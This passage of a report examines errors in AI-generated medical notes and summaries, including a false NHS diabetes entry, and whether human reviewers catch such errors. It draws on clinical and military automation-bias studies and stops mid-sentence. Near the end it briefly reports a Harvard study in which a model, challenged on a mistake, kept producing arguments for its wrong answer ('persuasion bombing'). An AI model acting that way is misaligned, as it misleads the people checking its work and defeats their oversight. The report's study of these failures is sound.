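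That August *The Guardian* reported that an Israeli military unit was storing recordings of civilians' phone calls on Azure, and Microsoft opened a second review. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (2025) that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report and had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the ministry.

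The reason was mass surveillance, which Microsoft's terms forbid, not targeting errors. Smith wrote that the review examined Microsoft's own business records, not the customer's content. That protects customers' privacy, but it means the reviewers couldn't have found a mistranslated call.

In December, Microsoft shareholders rejected a proposal for the company to assess how well its human rights checks work, according to The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review* (2026). Arab News' *Microsoft to tighten human rights controls following inquiry* (2026) reports that the company finished its review in June 2026 and promised policy reviews, clearer guidance for staff and tougher checks before it signs contracts.

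Other suppliers disclosed less. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had no partnership with Israel's military, though the military was buying OpenAI's models through Azure. Google said it was committed to AI "that protects people". Amazon declined to comment and never acknowledged a request for transparency from the EFF, an American digital rights group.

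## False entries in medical records

In 2025 a healthy man in London in his mid-20s received a letter inviting him to a diabetic eye screening, though no doctor had ever diagnosed him with diabetes. An AI tool had written the diagnosis into a summary that went into his medical record. Medical researchers have counted errors like this in drafts written by language models. Armed forces have published no comparable counts for the systems they use, so medical studies give a better idea of how common such errors are.

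### From a hospital visit to a screening letter

Nolan (2025), in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, describes the case for the magazine *Fortune*, which reviewed the man's records. His GP practice used Annie, a tool made by the company Anima Health, to help process incoming documents. Annie drafts a summary of each document and suggests codes for it, and a member of staff is supposed to check both before filing. The error passed through four steps:

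1. Around the time the man went to hospital with severe tonsillitis, Annie produced a summary that did not mention tonsillitis. It reported chest pain, shortness of breath and probable heart disease. It also listed type 2 diabetes, with drugs and doses, and gave the hospital's address as "Health Hospital", 456 Care Road, Health City.
2. A member of staff noticed the mistake and began to correct the summary, but got distracted and saved the original version.
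3. The screening service sent its invitation, presumably because the record now listed diabetes.
4. The day after he opened the letter, the man had a routine blood test. The nurse questioned the diagnosis, and they looked through his record together. He later requested the full record and found that the entry carried the label "generated by Annie AI".

Anima did not respond to *Fortune*'s questions. Matthew Noble, a doctor who spoke for the National Health Service (NHS), gave the account of the distracted employee and called the episode a "one-off case of human error". Another NHS employee told Nolan that such mistakes are "fairly inevitable" when an AI system produces completely inaccurate summaries. This employee has the better argument, because saving the wrong version would have done no harm if the draft had been right. Telling staff to read more carefully wouldn't have helped, since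 the reviewer had already found the error.

Nobody has explained publicly what went wrong inside Annie. The address looks like filler from a sample letter, so a mix-up with another real patient is unlikely. The software may have failed to read the hospital's letter, and the model, given little or no text, may have written a typical summary, which would be a hallucination. Anima's *Release notes v1.3.12* (2023) warned of a similar error in Annie's summaries of patients' requests. If a patient wrote only "medicine", Annie might report that the patient wanted to discuss side effects. Alternatively, Annie's instructions may have included an invented letter as an example, and the model may have summarised that one, which would be a context-mixing error. In either case, an automatic check of the hospital's name against a list of real hospitals could have stopped the summary.

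The man worried only briefly, but a doctor treating him in an emergency might have relied on the record, which falsely listed heart disease and drugs he had never taken.

### Counting errors sentence by sentence

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) report what they believe is the largest manual check of clinical notes written by a language model. They ran 18 experiments with 25 consultations each, mostly using GPT-4 to turn transcripts of mock GP appointments into notes. They changed the instructions or the steps of the process between experiments.

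Fifty doctors checked the notes. Two of them compared each sentence of a note with the transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. A sentence in the note counted as a hallucination if the transcript didn't support it, and a clinically relevant sentence from the transcript counted as an omission if the note left it out. An error was major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

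| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Errors | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 | 286 |

Asgari and colleagues stress that hallucinations were much more likely than omissions to be major (44% against 17%). But omissions were so much more common that major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one. A reviewer who checks only what is in the note will miss the omissions.

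The study's definition of hallucination covers several kinds of error. Fabrications made up 43% of hallucinations. Another 17%, or 33 sentences, were "contextual", meaning that the model mixed unrelated topics. This category is the closest to context mixing and accounted for about one in 400 of all sentences. In 10% of hallucinations, the model guessed at the cause of a condition.

The remaining 30% were negations, which reversed a fact. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* describes an error of this kind in England. A test result read "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a kind of nerve damage seen in multiple sclerosis. The software dropped "null", and the patient was told of nerve damage that the test had not found.

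Small changes to the set-up made a large difference to the number of errors. After one revision instructed the model to record important negative findings and to write "unknown" where the transcript gave no status for a problem, major omissions fell from 24 to 10 across 25 notes. Major hallucinations fell from 4 to 1, though a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

Another change increased errors, although it looked like a safeguard. The model first extracted a list of separate facts from the transcript and then wrote the note from that list. Compared with the same earlier set-up, major hallucinations rose from 4 to 25 and major omissions from 24 to 47. One possible reason is that a fact on a list lacks the surrounding words that show whom it concerns or when it was true.

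The 1.47% figure is probably too low for systems that also transcribe speech, because the researchers gave the model finished transcripts and so left out speech-recognition errors. It is probably too high for better set-ups or newer models, because it averages good and bad set-ups and comes from a 2023 version of GPT-4. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, which sells this kind of software, and they refined their instructions to the model on the same consultations they used for comparison, so the best results may not hold for new patients. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting such studies, gives a range of 1.47% to 61.6% for published hallucination rates in medical summaries, with the figure from Asgari and colleagues the lowest.

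### AI scribes in working clinics

An AI scribe is software that listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's note. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of one at the University of California, Davis. In July and August 2024, 31 doctors used it to draft 7,545 notes and graded 356 of the drafts for errors. They also rated, from 0 to 5, how dangerous each error would be if it stayed in the note.

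| Type of error | Drafts affected | Rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 64 (18.0%) | 7 |
| Hallucination | 41 (11.5%) | 9 |
| Real information wrongly included or attributed | 33 (9.3%) | 5 |
| Bias | 4 (1.1%) | 2 |

Some drafts had more than one serious error, so the total number of drafts affected is 19, or 5.3%. One wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes, as Annie's summary did. Another added an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which the doctor had not proposed.

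Because of the sample size alone, the true rate of serious errors could be anywhere from about 3% to 8%. If the 5.3% rate held for all 7,545 drafts, about 400 contained a serious error. The doctors were volunteers who graded drafts from their own consultations, usually on the same day. They had no independent check against a recording, so they may have missed errors that matched what they expected to read.

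Other studies support the finding that these errors are common, though they measure different things. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, 47% of the staff who answered a survey had seen hallucinations during a trial in outpatient clinics, and a fifth of those had seen them frequently. The invented details included drug allergies, blood pressure readings and smoking status. These figures do not show how many notes were wrong.

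The government of Ontario, in Canada, tested many products on the same material. Its purchasing agency gave two simulated consultations to every company that wanted to sell AI scribes to the province's health services. Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reports the results for the 20 products that the agency approved:

- Nine fabricated information. Some wrote that the doctor had found no masses, or had ordered blood tests, when the recording mentioned neither.
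- Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed.
- Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests.

Twelve products recorded the wrong drug, so at least 12 of the 40 notes (30%) were wrong. The rate in ordinary notes may differ, since a single hard-to-hear drug name in one recording could have caused all twelve errors. Participants in a discussion summarised by the C.D. Howe Institute (2026) also pointed out that the results apply to products in use up to the summer of 2025, and that the software changes quickly.

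### Facts about the wrong person

Conversations during a medical appointment often include details about people other than the patient, such as a relative's illness or a staff member's question about someone else. AI scribes can record these details in the patient's notes. *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, an interview study, describes one draft that recorded a spouse's organ transplant as the patient's and another that included a discussion of chemotherapy from when a nurse came in to ask about a different patient. At Davis, a draft listed a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's.

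*From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, a review of the technology, explains how speaker-labelling errors can create false entries. The software divides the recording into stretches of speech, groups them by speaker and labels each speaker as doctor, patient or relative. Even if it transcribes every word correctly, a wrong label can turn a doctor's question into a symptom the patient reported, or a relative's illness into the patient's.

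AI scribes can also confuse when events happened. In *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, cardiologists report that their own scribe wrote "Advice: continue chemotherapy" in a draft after a patient had talked about past cancer treatment. A scribe at Davis confused a drug that a patient had stopped years earlier with one stopped the day before.

None of these studies counted wrong-person errors separately. The nearest figure is the 9.3% of drafts at Davis in which the scribe wrongly included or attributed something people had actually said. That category also covers irrelevant details and mistakes about dates, so doctors probably noticed a fact about the wrong person in well below 9.3% of drafts.

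*Eliminating Nonvalue-Added Tasks in Health Care*, a small study of an orthopaedic clinic, found critical inaccuracies in six of 68 draft notes. In five of them, the software had put background words or fragments of conversation in key parts of the note. The sixth repeated a three-word phrase that nobody had spoken. Six drafts are too few to be sure, but they suggest that software still invents speech, a known fault of OpenAI's Whisper, and that putting real words in the wrong place may now be the more common fault.

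AI scribes can also get patients' identity details wrong. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* tested a scribe that used video as well as sound to record simulated medication histories. The scribe got 46 of 2,160 items wrong, about 2%. Nine of the errors were in dates of birth, which clinics use to make sure they have the right patient. In another, the scribe recorded a prawn allergy as no known allergies.

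### What the rates mean for one clinic day

Suppose a GP sees 25 patients a day and uses software to draft every note. Each experiment by Asgari and colleagues covered 25 consultations, so dividing their totals by 18 gives the expected errors for such a day. For the scribe at Davis, the expected number of drafts with a serious error is

25 × 19/356 ≈ 1.3.

| Rate used | Expected in 25 drafts |
|---|---|
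| Asgari and colleagues, average of all experiments | 4.7 major hallucinations, 15.9 major omissions |
| Asgari and colleagues, fewest major hallucinations | 1 major hallucination, 10 major omissions |
| Asgari and colleagues, fewest major omissions | 2 major hallucinations, no major omissions |
| Taylor and colleagues | 1.3 drafts with a serious error |

The rows are not strictly comparable. A "major" error in the first study is one that could affect diagnosis or treatment, while the last row includes only errors that the doctor thought could cause serious harm. If errors are independent, the GP would have no serious errors on only about one day in four, even using the last row's figures.

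At 1.3 drafts a day, a GP who works 220 days a year would have nearly 300 to correct. If the GP corrected nine in ten, about 29 would still go into patients' records with errors. Nine in ten is an assumption and may be too high, since the doctors at Davis made no changes to 15% of the drafts that had editing data.

No one knows how many of these errors would injure someone. All the ratings describe what could happen, and many false entries are never used for a decision. Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) quotes the Nuffield Trust, a health research charity, as saying that studies have measured how much time scribes save but have found out very little about the effects of saving that time. Healthwatch, the official watchdog for patients, began its research because patients had reported scribes' errors in their records.

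### Doctors make errors too

An error rate for AI-written notes means little without one for notes that doctors write. Asgari and colleagues cite earlier research in which human-written notes contained an average of one error and four omissions. The GPT-4 notes in their own study averaged 0.42 hallucinations and 3.8 omissions. On these figures, the GPT-4 notes had fewer errors than the doctors' notes and about as many omissions, but different people counted them, using different definitions.

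The same researchers also asked clinicians to write notes from the transcripts and checked them the same way. The clinicians' notes had fewer omissions and slightly more hallucinations than the model's. This is the fairer comparison, although writing from a transcript differs somewhat from writing a note after seeing a patient.

A study in emergency medicine was less favourable to the software. *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* compared physicians' and a model's notes for passing patients from the emergency department to another team. On a scale from 1 to 5, the physicians' notes scored 4.90 for correctness and the model's scored 4.52. For patient safety, the scores were 4.50 and 4.06. The study is from 2024, and newer models may have closed the gap.

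Medical records also contained errors before AI scribes arrived. In a 2025 survey reported by Pharmacy Business, 23% of adults in England said they had noticed mistakes or missing details in their records. Of those who reported inaccuracies, 16% found wrong information about their medication.

The evidence therefore doesn't show that AI drafts contain more errors than doctors' own notes, and for invented details the best direct comparison slightly favours the software. But the software can make errors that reviewers don't expect. The Dutch-language scribe that the cardiologists used turned pantoprazole, a stomach drug, into *plantenzorg* ("plant care"). That error is easy to spot, but anyone who wasn't there would find it much harder to catch a fluent account of heart disease in a patient who had tonsillitis.

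### When the source is already wrong

Once a false entry is in a record, another model may summarise the record for the next doctor. *Multi-model assurance analysis* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) tested how models handle such false information. The researchers wrote 300 short patient cases, which doctors checked, and planted one invented detail in each. They counted how often a model accepted the detail and elaborated on it. The invented details included a blood test called "serum neurostatin" and a symptom called "cardiac spiral sign" (HealthDay, *AI chatbots easily misled by fake medical info*).

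Across six models, the rate ranged from 50% to 82%. *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, a statement from Mount Sinai, the hospital where several of the researchers work, describes the answers as confident and entirely wrong. The average was 66%, and a one-line warning in the prompt lowered it to 44%, according to *Clinical AI hallucination*, a summary of the research by the software company Respan. Reducing the randomness in the models' word choice did not help.

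These figures aren't directly comparable with the much lower 1.47% from Asgari and colleagues, because every case in the test contained a planted false detail, such as a made-up blood test, and most real records don't. The test is a better guide to what happens after a first error than to how often first errors occur. If one record in 100 had such a detail and a model elaborated on it 66% of the time, the error would appear in 0.66% of summaries.

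The test is also hard because the model can't check an invented term against the rest of the record. The false diabetes diagnosis in London might have been easier to question. A model with access to the man's blood results could have noticed that they didn't fit, though it might equally have accepted the diagnosis.

Newer models do not always do better. Respan reports a follow-up in which GPT-5 elaborated on the planted detail in 65% of cases, against 53% for the older GPT-4o. OpenAI has since released stronger models than GPT-5, so this result is weak evidence about current ones. HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren't immune to medical misinformation* describes a much larger study by some of the same researchers, which used 20 models and more than 3.4 million prompts. Some prompts were real hospital discharge notes into which the researchers had inserted one false recommendation.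 Eyal Klang, one of the researchers, concluded that how a claim is written affects the models' responses more than whether it is correct. *Accessing LLM vulnerability to medical misinformation* reports that larger models tended to be harder to mislead, with some exceptions.

Scribes also pass on people's mistakes. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* simulated consultations in which a human interpreter made 20 errors. One scribe carried 11 of them into the note and another carried 12. The first scribe repeated 8 of the 10 errors that changed the patient's words, and the second repeated all 10. They repeated only 3 and 2, respectively, of the errors that changed the clinician's words, perhaps because they could use what the clinician had originally said. As with a stale record, comparing the note with its source would not reveal the mistake.

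### What regulators and inspectors ask for

NHS England issued guidance on AI scribes in April 2025. According to the Auditor General of Ontario's summary, it says hospitals and doctors should use only products registered as Class I medical devices, and suppliers must meet clinical requirements that establish accuracy. Two months later, according to Nolan, NHS England warned GPs and hospitals that unapproved scribes could put patients at risk. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* says staff must check each note before it goes into the record and are responsible for its accuracy.

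The Annie case is a reason to doubt that registration does much. Anima had registered Annie as a Class I device, the lowest risk class, which also includes bandages and examination lights. Manufacturers of most Class I devices assess their own products. In June 2025, a month before *Fortune* published its story, Anima's *Full Compliance with NHS England AVT Requirements* (2025) stated that the company met all of NHS England's requirements for scribes. Annie was not working as a scribe when it summarized the hospital visit, so the statement may well have been true, but patients could not learn from it how often Annie makes mistakes in either function.

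Brendan Delaney, a GP and professor at Imperial College London, told Nolan that many such products should be in Class 2a, which has stricter controls. Anima was then seeking Class 2a status. Delaney's argument is reasonable, because a tool that rewrites medical information does more than record it, but no one has published a comparison of error rates between the two classes.

The evidence for checking every note is stronger. If about one draft in 20 contains a serious error, filing drafts unread would be reckless. But the studies do not show that checking is enough. In London, the check failed after the reviewer had found the mistake. The Auditor General of Ontario recommends that AI scribes require users to confirm that they have reviewed each note. That would discourage people from skipping the review, but the distracted employee might still have confirmed the wrong version in good faith.

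Ontario's purchasing rules based 4% of a company's score on the accuracy of the notes and 30% on the company's presence in Ontario. The rules set no minimum for accuracy, so a product could score zero on it and still win approval. The auditor recommends a higher weight and a minimum score for accuracy, and the test results support both changes.

In the United States, the Office of Inspector General (OIG) of the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs a large health service for military veterans, examined general chatbots rather than scribes. In January, VA OIG's *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned of a possible risk to patients, and VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) gave the full findings in June. The VA let its staff use two chatbots, VA GPT and Microsoft's Copilot Chat, with patients'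 information. On one internal site, staff had shared 135 prompts, of which 79 were clinical. Most of the clinical prompts were for writing notes or summarising a patient's care, and nobody at the VA was responsible for testing them.

The VA was also piloting an AI scribe, which it classed as "high-impact", so it had to test the scribe before use and monitor it afterwards. It had not classed the chatbots as high-impact, although staff used them for much the same work. VA leaders compared the chatbots to search engines. The inspectors rejected the comparison because a search engine finds existing pages, while a chatbot writes new text that may end up in a medical record.

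The inspectors made three recommendations:

1. Define which clinical uses of the chatbots are allowed, and who oversees them.
2. Consider applying the scribe's safeguards to the chatbots.
3. Add AI to the existing system for reporting risks to patients, and train staff to recognise and report AI errors.

The experiments by Asgari and colleagues support the first two. One change in the process raised major hallucinations from 4 to 25, so a health service has good reason to test a prompt before thousands of people use it and again after each change. The inspectors cite the study's hallucination rate, but it came from a product team's own prompts, and prompts that VA staff write for themselves could produce more or fewer hallucinations.

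The VA's own data support the third recommendation. Its safety reporting system receives about 180,000 reports a year, and when the inspectors searched it for any mention of AI, they found none. AI could still have caused errors, because the form had no category for AI and the VA could not identify which records a chatbot had helped to write. If a patient received the wrong dose because of a false summary, staff would probably have reported it only as a medication error.

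In London, the label "generated by Annie AI" let the patient trace the false diabetes entry to its source. A similar label on VA records would not prevent the first error, but it would let investigators find other notes written with a faulty prompt, which is hard when AI text looks like text written by people. The VA accepted the second and third recommendations in full and the first in principle, and set April 2027 as the target for completing all three.

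## Whether human reviewers catch the errors

Hospitals and armed forces both count on a person to check a model's output before anyone acts on it. Sometimes this works, as when officials stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship and when an Israeli officer noticed that software had wrongly presented a payment as part of a weapon. Such cases don't show how many errors reviewers miss, so researchers plant errors and count how many the reviewers catch.

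### Doctors who edited AI drafts

Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages in a simulation, each with an AI-drafted reply that the doctor could edit before sending. Four of the drafts contained a factual error or a potentially harmful omission. According to *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, PcMED Project's summary of the study, the doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average. For each faulty draft, at least 13 of the 20 doctors missed the problem, and only one doctor fixed all four drafts.

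Some of the doctors who missed an error had edited the draft. epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unchanged, while 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors (65% to 75%) failed to fix the errors. So in roughly 20% to 40% of cases, a doctor changed the text but left the error in. A record that someone edited a draft is therefore poor evidence that they checked its facts. The doctors' impressions were also a poor guide to errors, since 90% of them called the drafts trustworthy.

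The study was small, with twenty doctors and four errors, and a doctor who knew the patient might have noticed more. But more than one in five drafts were faulty, which gave the doctors plenty of chances to become suspicious.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the usual explanation for results like these. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes two forms. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, as an officer would by attacking the *Bronte* because software had ranked it high. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. Staff who took the lack of an alert from Maven as a sign that a target record was up to date would have made this error.

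People can also trust a machine too little, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected its output.

Following a machine's advice is a bias only when people rely on it more than its accuracy justifies, for example by skipping an easy check that would have exposed an error. If software is right 95% of the time and an analyst working alone is right 80% of the time, the analyst will make fewer mistakes by always following the software than by always ignoring it, but will repeat all of its errors.

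*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o as well as ordinary medical references. Half of the doctors got unaltered suggestions. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the suggestions for three of the six cases.

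Reviewers who didn't know which doctors had received the errors scored the diagnostic reasoning. Doctors averaged 84.9% with error-free suggestions and 73.3% with the faulty set, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, scores in those cases were about 28 points lower. The doctors' first choice of diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free suggestions and 76.1% with the faulty set. On the same assumption, about 62% of first choices were right where the suggestion was wrong. The doctors therefore overcame bad advice more often than not, but it still led them to miss many diagnoses. Both groups had AI, so the trial doesn't show how either would have done without it.

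Bad advice from people may do similar damage. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) had 295 online participants judge whether 80 faces were real or computer-generated. They told one group that the advice it received came from AI and the other that it came from people. Half of the advice was wrong. On average, participants agreed with wrong AI advice on 17.9 faces out of 40 and with wrong human advice on 16.7, and overall the source made no significant difference. The wrong AI advice added only about five mistakes, since people who had judged these faces without advice in an earlier study got about a third wrong, which would be about 13 in 40.

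The order of a list can affect how experts review it. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an experiment with fingerprint examiners, who normally get a list of possible matches that software has ranked by similarity. When the researchers shuffled the list, examiners spent more time on whichever print the software seemed to have ranked first. Officers who work from a ranked target list might also spend more time on the first entry.

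### Cadets, soldiers and aircraft

In the largest of these experiments, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a simple military task. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, they then got a recommendation from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was correct.

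People with moderate knowledge and experience of AI were the most likely to change their answers after AI advice. Their estimated chance of doing so was 25%, compared with 20% for those with the least knowledge and experience and 16% for those with the most. These figures combine changes for the better with changes for the worse, so they do not measure how many errors people caught. Participants also got only 53% of the practice aircraft right, close to the 50% expected from guessing, so they had little to lose by taking advice.

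In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 of the earlier participants who were 25 or under and had some university education. In the easier rounds, where a careful look was enough to identify the aircraft, cadets switched to wrong AI advice about 8% of the time and civilians about 18%. The estimates account for differences in age, sex, practice scores and background in AI.

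Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the gap, but they don't claim to have proved it. The civilians had also taken part three years earlier, before chatbots were common. The cadets switched almost twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. Trusting a tested adviser more is usually sensible, but it gained the cadets nothing because this adviser was wrong just as often as the other one. Officers could likewise trust a system too much because of its supplier's assurances.

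The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, and concludes that aversion is much more common than automation bias. The 45% looks too high. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, about 524 trials should have included AI advice. The paper's total of 516 is so close to this that it probably includes trials in which the cadet's first answer already matched the advice. A cadet who started with the right answer and kept it would then count as having rejected the AI.

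The best evidence for aversion comes from "Black Box Warfare", a study in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel made combat decisions with a close copy of a real targeting system. According to its abstract, quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), participants were strongly averse to the system's advice, especially when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. Features that explained the recommendations reduced the aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluations.

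This counts against the idea that soldiers approve whatever a computer recommends. It's weaker evidence that they catch errors, because a reviewer who rejects 20% of recommendations at random will stop 20% of the bad ones and lose 20% of the good ones. A language model may also make up the reasons it gives for a recommendation.

Organisations can also produce what looks like automation bias when no individual is biased. An officer may distrust a recommendation but approve it anyway because orders or lack of time leave no real choice. Kahn and colleagues make a similar point about organisations that instruct staff, in their procedures, to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. In Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots*, a former senior military official says that demand for new targets grows as any conflict goes on.

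### Why rare errors are easier to miss

Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with software that was constantly accurate than with software whose accuracy varied.

A reviewer who checks 30 items an hour, 2% of them wrong, will encounter an error about every hour and 40 minutes. If the error rate falls to 0.1%, the reviewer will encounter one about every 33 hours, or roughly one in a working week. With each correct item, the reviewer has more reason to expect the next to be correct, and careful checking feels more like wasted effort. The reviewer also gets less practice at recognizing errors.

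MIT News describes a study in which people used chatbots to judge whether news was accurate. During the experiment, a fifth of them gradually stopped relying on themselves and passively accepted what the AI told them.

Tiredness can add to the problem. In a test of detecting undersea threats, *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* found that tired participants became more confident in their false alarms. Software that pointed out possible targets did not improve alert participants' performance, but with its help, detection did not decline when participants were tired.

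### How many errors remain

The number of errors that get past review is

errors remaining = items × error rate × share of errors that reviewers miss.

Suppose a model produces 1,000 items, 2% of them are wrong, and reviewers catch 60% of the errors. They miss the other 40%, so

1,000 × 0.02 × 0.40 = 8

errors remain. If the reviewers missed two-thirds, like the doctors in Biro and colleagues' study, about 13 would remain.

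The share of errors that reviewers miss depends on the error rate. If developers halved the error rate to 1% and reviewers relaxed enough to miss 80% of errors instead of 40%, eight errors per 1,000 outputs would still get through. Attention may not drop that much, but a supplier who promises to halve the errors in the output cannot promise that review will leave half as many.

The formula also leaves out correct items that reviewers wrongly reject. In the example, 980 items are correct, and if reviewers reject 1% of them, they add about ten new mistakes to the eight that remain. Some would cause only harmless delays, but others, such as rejecting a true warning, could lead to deaths.

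### Errors that a summary hides

The share of errors that reviewers miss depends heavily on what they can see. Suppose an officer reviews the sentence "A patrol aircraft reports missile parts on the *Bronte*" in a model's briefing. The claim may really have come from an aircraft, or it may have come from an anonymous social media account. The sentence is the same either way, so an officer who has only the briefing can't tell whether it is true. More training or review time wouldn't change that. The officer would need information from outside the briefing, such as knowing from other work that no aircraft flew that day.

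Text that imitates a professional report can fool experts too. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a review of research on AI for intelligence drawn from public sources, cites a test in which experts judged fake reports on cyber threats genuine as often as authentic ones. Only ten experts took part, and the fakes were deliberate deceptions, so the result may not apply exactly to a model's accidental errors.

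A summary can also mislead by what it leaves out. War on the Rocks (2026) contrasts a commander who sees several plausible targets and picks the wrong one with a commander whose software has narrowed the options before any decision begins. The second commander may not know about the alternatives that the first could still reconsider.

Asking the model whether it's sure is a poor substitute for opening the source. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) reports on a Harvard study in which consultants tried to expose mistakes in a model's output. The model produced more arguments for its answer instead of correcting it, which the researchers called "persuasion bombing". An officer who questioned the sentence about the *Bronte* might get more arguments for it and still not see the anonymous post.

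### Ways to catch more errors

Some direct evidence supports warnings about particular answers. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later trial, 72 doctors with AI training worked through six cases with suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1, which were deliberately wrong in three cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each suggestion, a rating and a coloured traffic light that the researchers derived from three other models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, though the true benefit could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 14 points. Because these doctors saw the overall accuracy and the warnings on each suggestion together, the trial can't separate their effects.

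Only one of these measures, opening the original source, deals directly with the false sentence about the *Bronte*. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs make people engage critically with the output and verify it independently. Briefing software could show the source passage beside each claim, with its date and enough surrounding text to identify the ship. The reviewer should also be able to search the other documents, since the model may have picked the wrong passage. Reviewers would still need a newer source to detect an outdated record.

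A reviewer can write down an answer before seeing the AI's. An analyst might identify a building from a recent image before opening its database entry, so that any disagreement is on record before the label can influence the analyst. Everyone in the aircraft experiments judged first, and some still abandoned right answers for wrong ones. Because nobody saw the AI's answer first, the experiments can't show how much the order helped. Judging first also takes up much of the time that the software was supposed to save.

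If two reviewers each miss 40% of errors and their misses are independent, both will miss only 16%, leaving about three errors instead of eight. But real reviewers tend to miss the same errors. In Biro and colleagues' study, 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors missed each error, so two doctors picked at random would both have missed it between 41% and 55% of the time. That is still clearly better than one doctor, but it depends on the second not seeing the first one's approval, since the second might then check less carefully.

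Two separate readings also help estimate how many errors both reviewers missed. Suppose the first reviewer finds 12 errors, the second finds 10, and six are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the errors the first one found, so those 10 are probably about half of all the errors, for a total of about 20. Together they found 16, so about four are left. If some errors are hard for everyone to spot, the true number will be higher.

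**Planted test errors.** Airport security services test their screeners by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images of ordinary bags. An intelligence unit could likewise plant false statements in drafts. This would give reviewers errors to find when real ones are rare, and it would let the unit measure the share they miss, which is otherwise hard to know. If reviewers caught 30 of 50 planted errors, the unit could estimate that they catch 60% of errors, give or take about 14 percentage points.

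The planted errors would have to resemble real ones, because a reviewer who finds every misspelled name may still miss a correct name attached to the wrong ship. The unit would also have to remove the planted errors before the draft left the unit, because a planted target on an operational list would be as dangerous as a hallucinated one.

**Time for review.** The doctors in Qazi and colleagues' first trial had an average of 12.5 minutes per case. At that pace, reviewing 1,000 items would take 208 hours, or 26 eight-hour working days. At the 20 seconds that one officer described for Lavender's targets in Gaza, it would take less than six hours. An organisation that doesn't have time to review everything at the slower pace could reserve it for the statements that a decision depends on. Reviewers would need to check the claim about missile parts against the source documents, but perhaps not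 the *Bronte*'s exact speed.

Managers also have to account for the time corrections take. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study of 146,000 online conversations between patients and doctors, and warns that mistakes in AI-drafted replies can take up doctors' time. If managers staff as though every draft were correct, reviewers will have to rush when the drafts are bad.

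### Would trained professionals do better?

Defenders of human review can fairly object that much of this evidence comes from conditions unlike an analyst's work. Online volunteers who judge faces have no career at stake, and nobody dies if a student misidentifies a drawing of an aircraft. A real analyst knows the region, can phone a colleague and may have several hours to decide. Training also seems to help, since cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as civilians of a similar age.

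Experience helps as well, though less than one might hope. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The radiologists rated this share of mammograms correctly:

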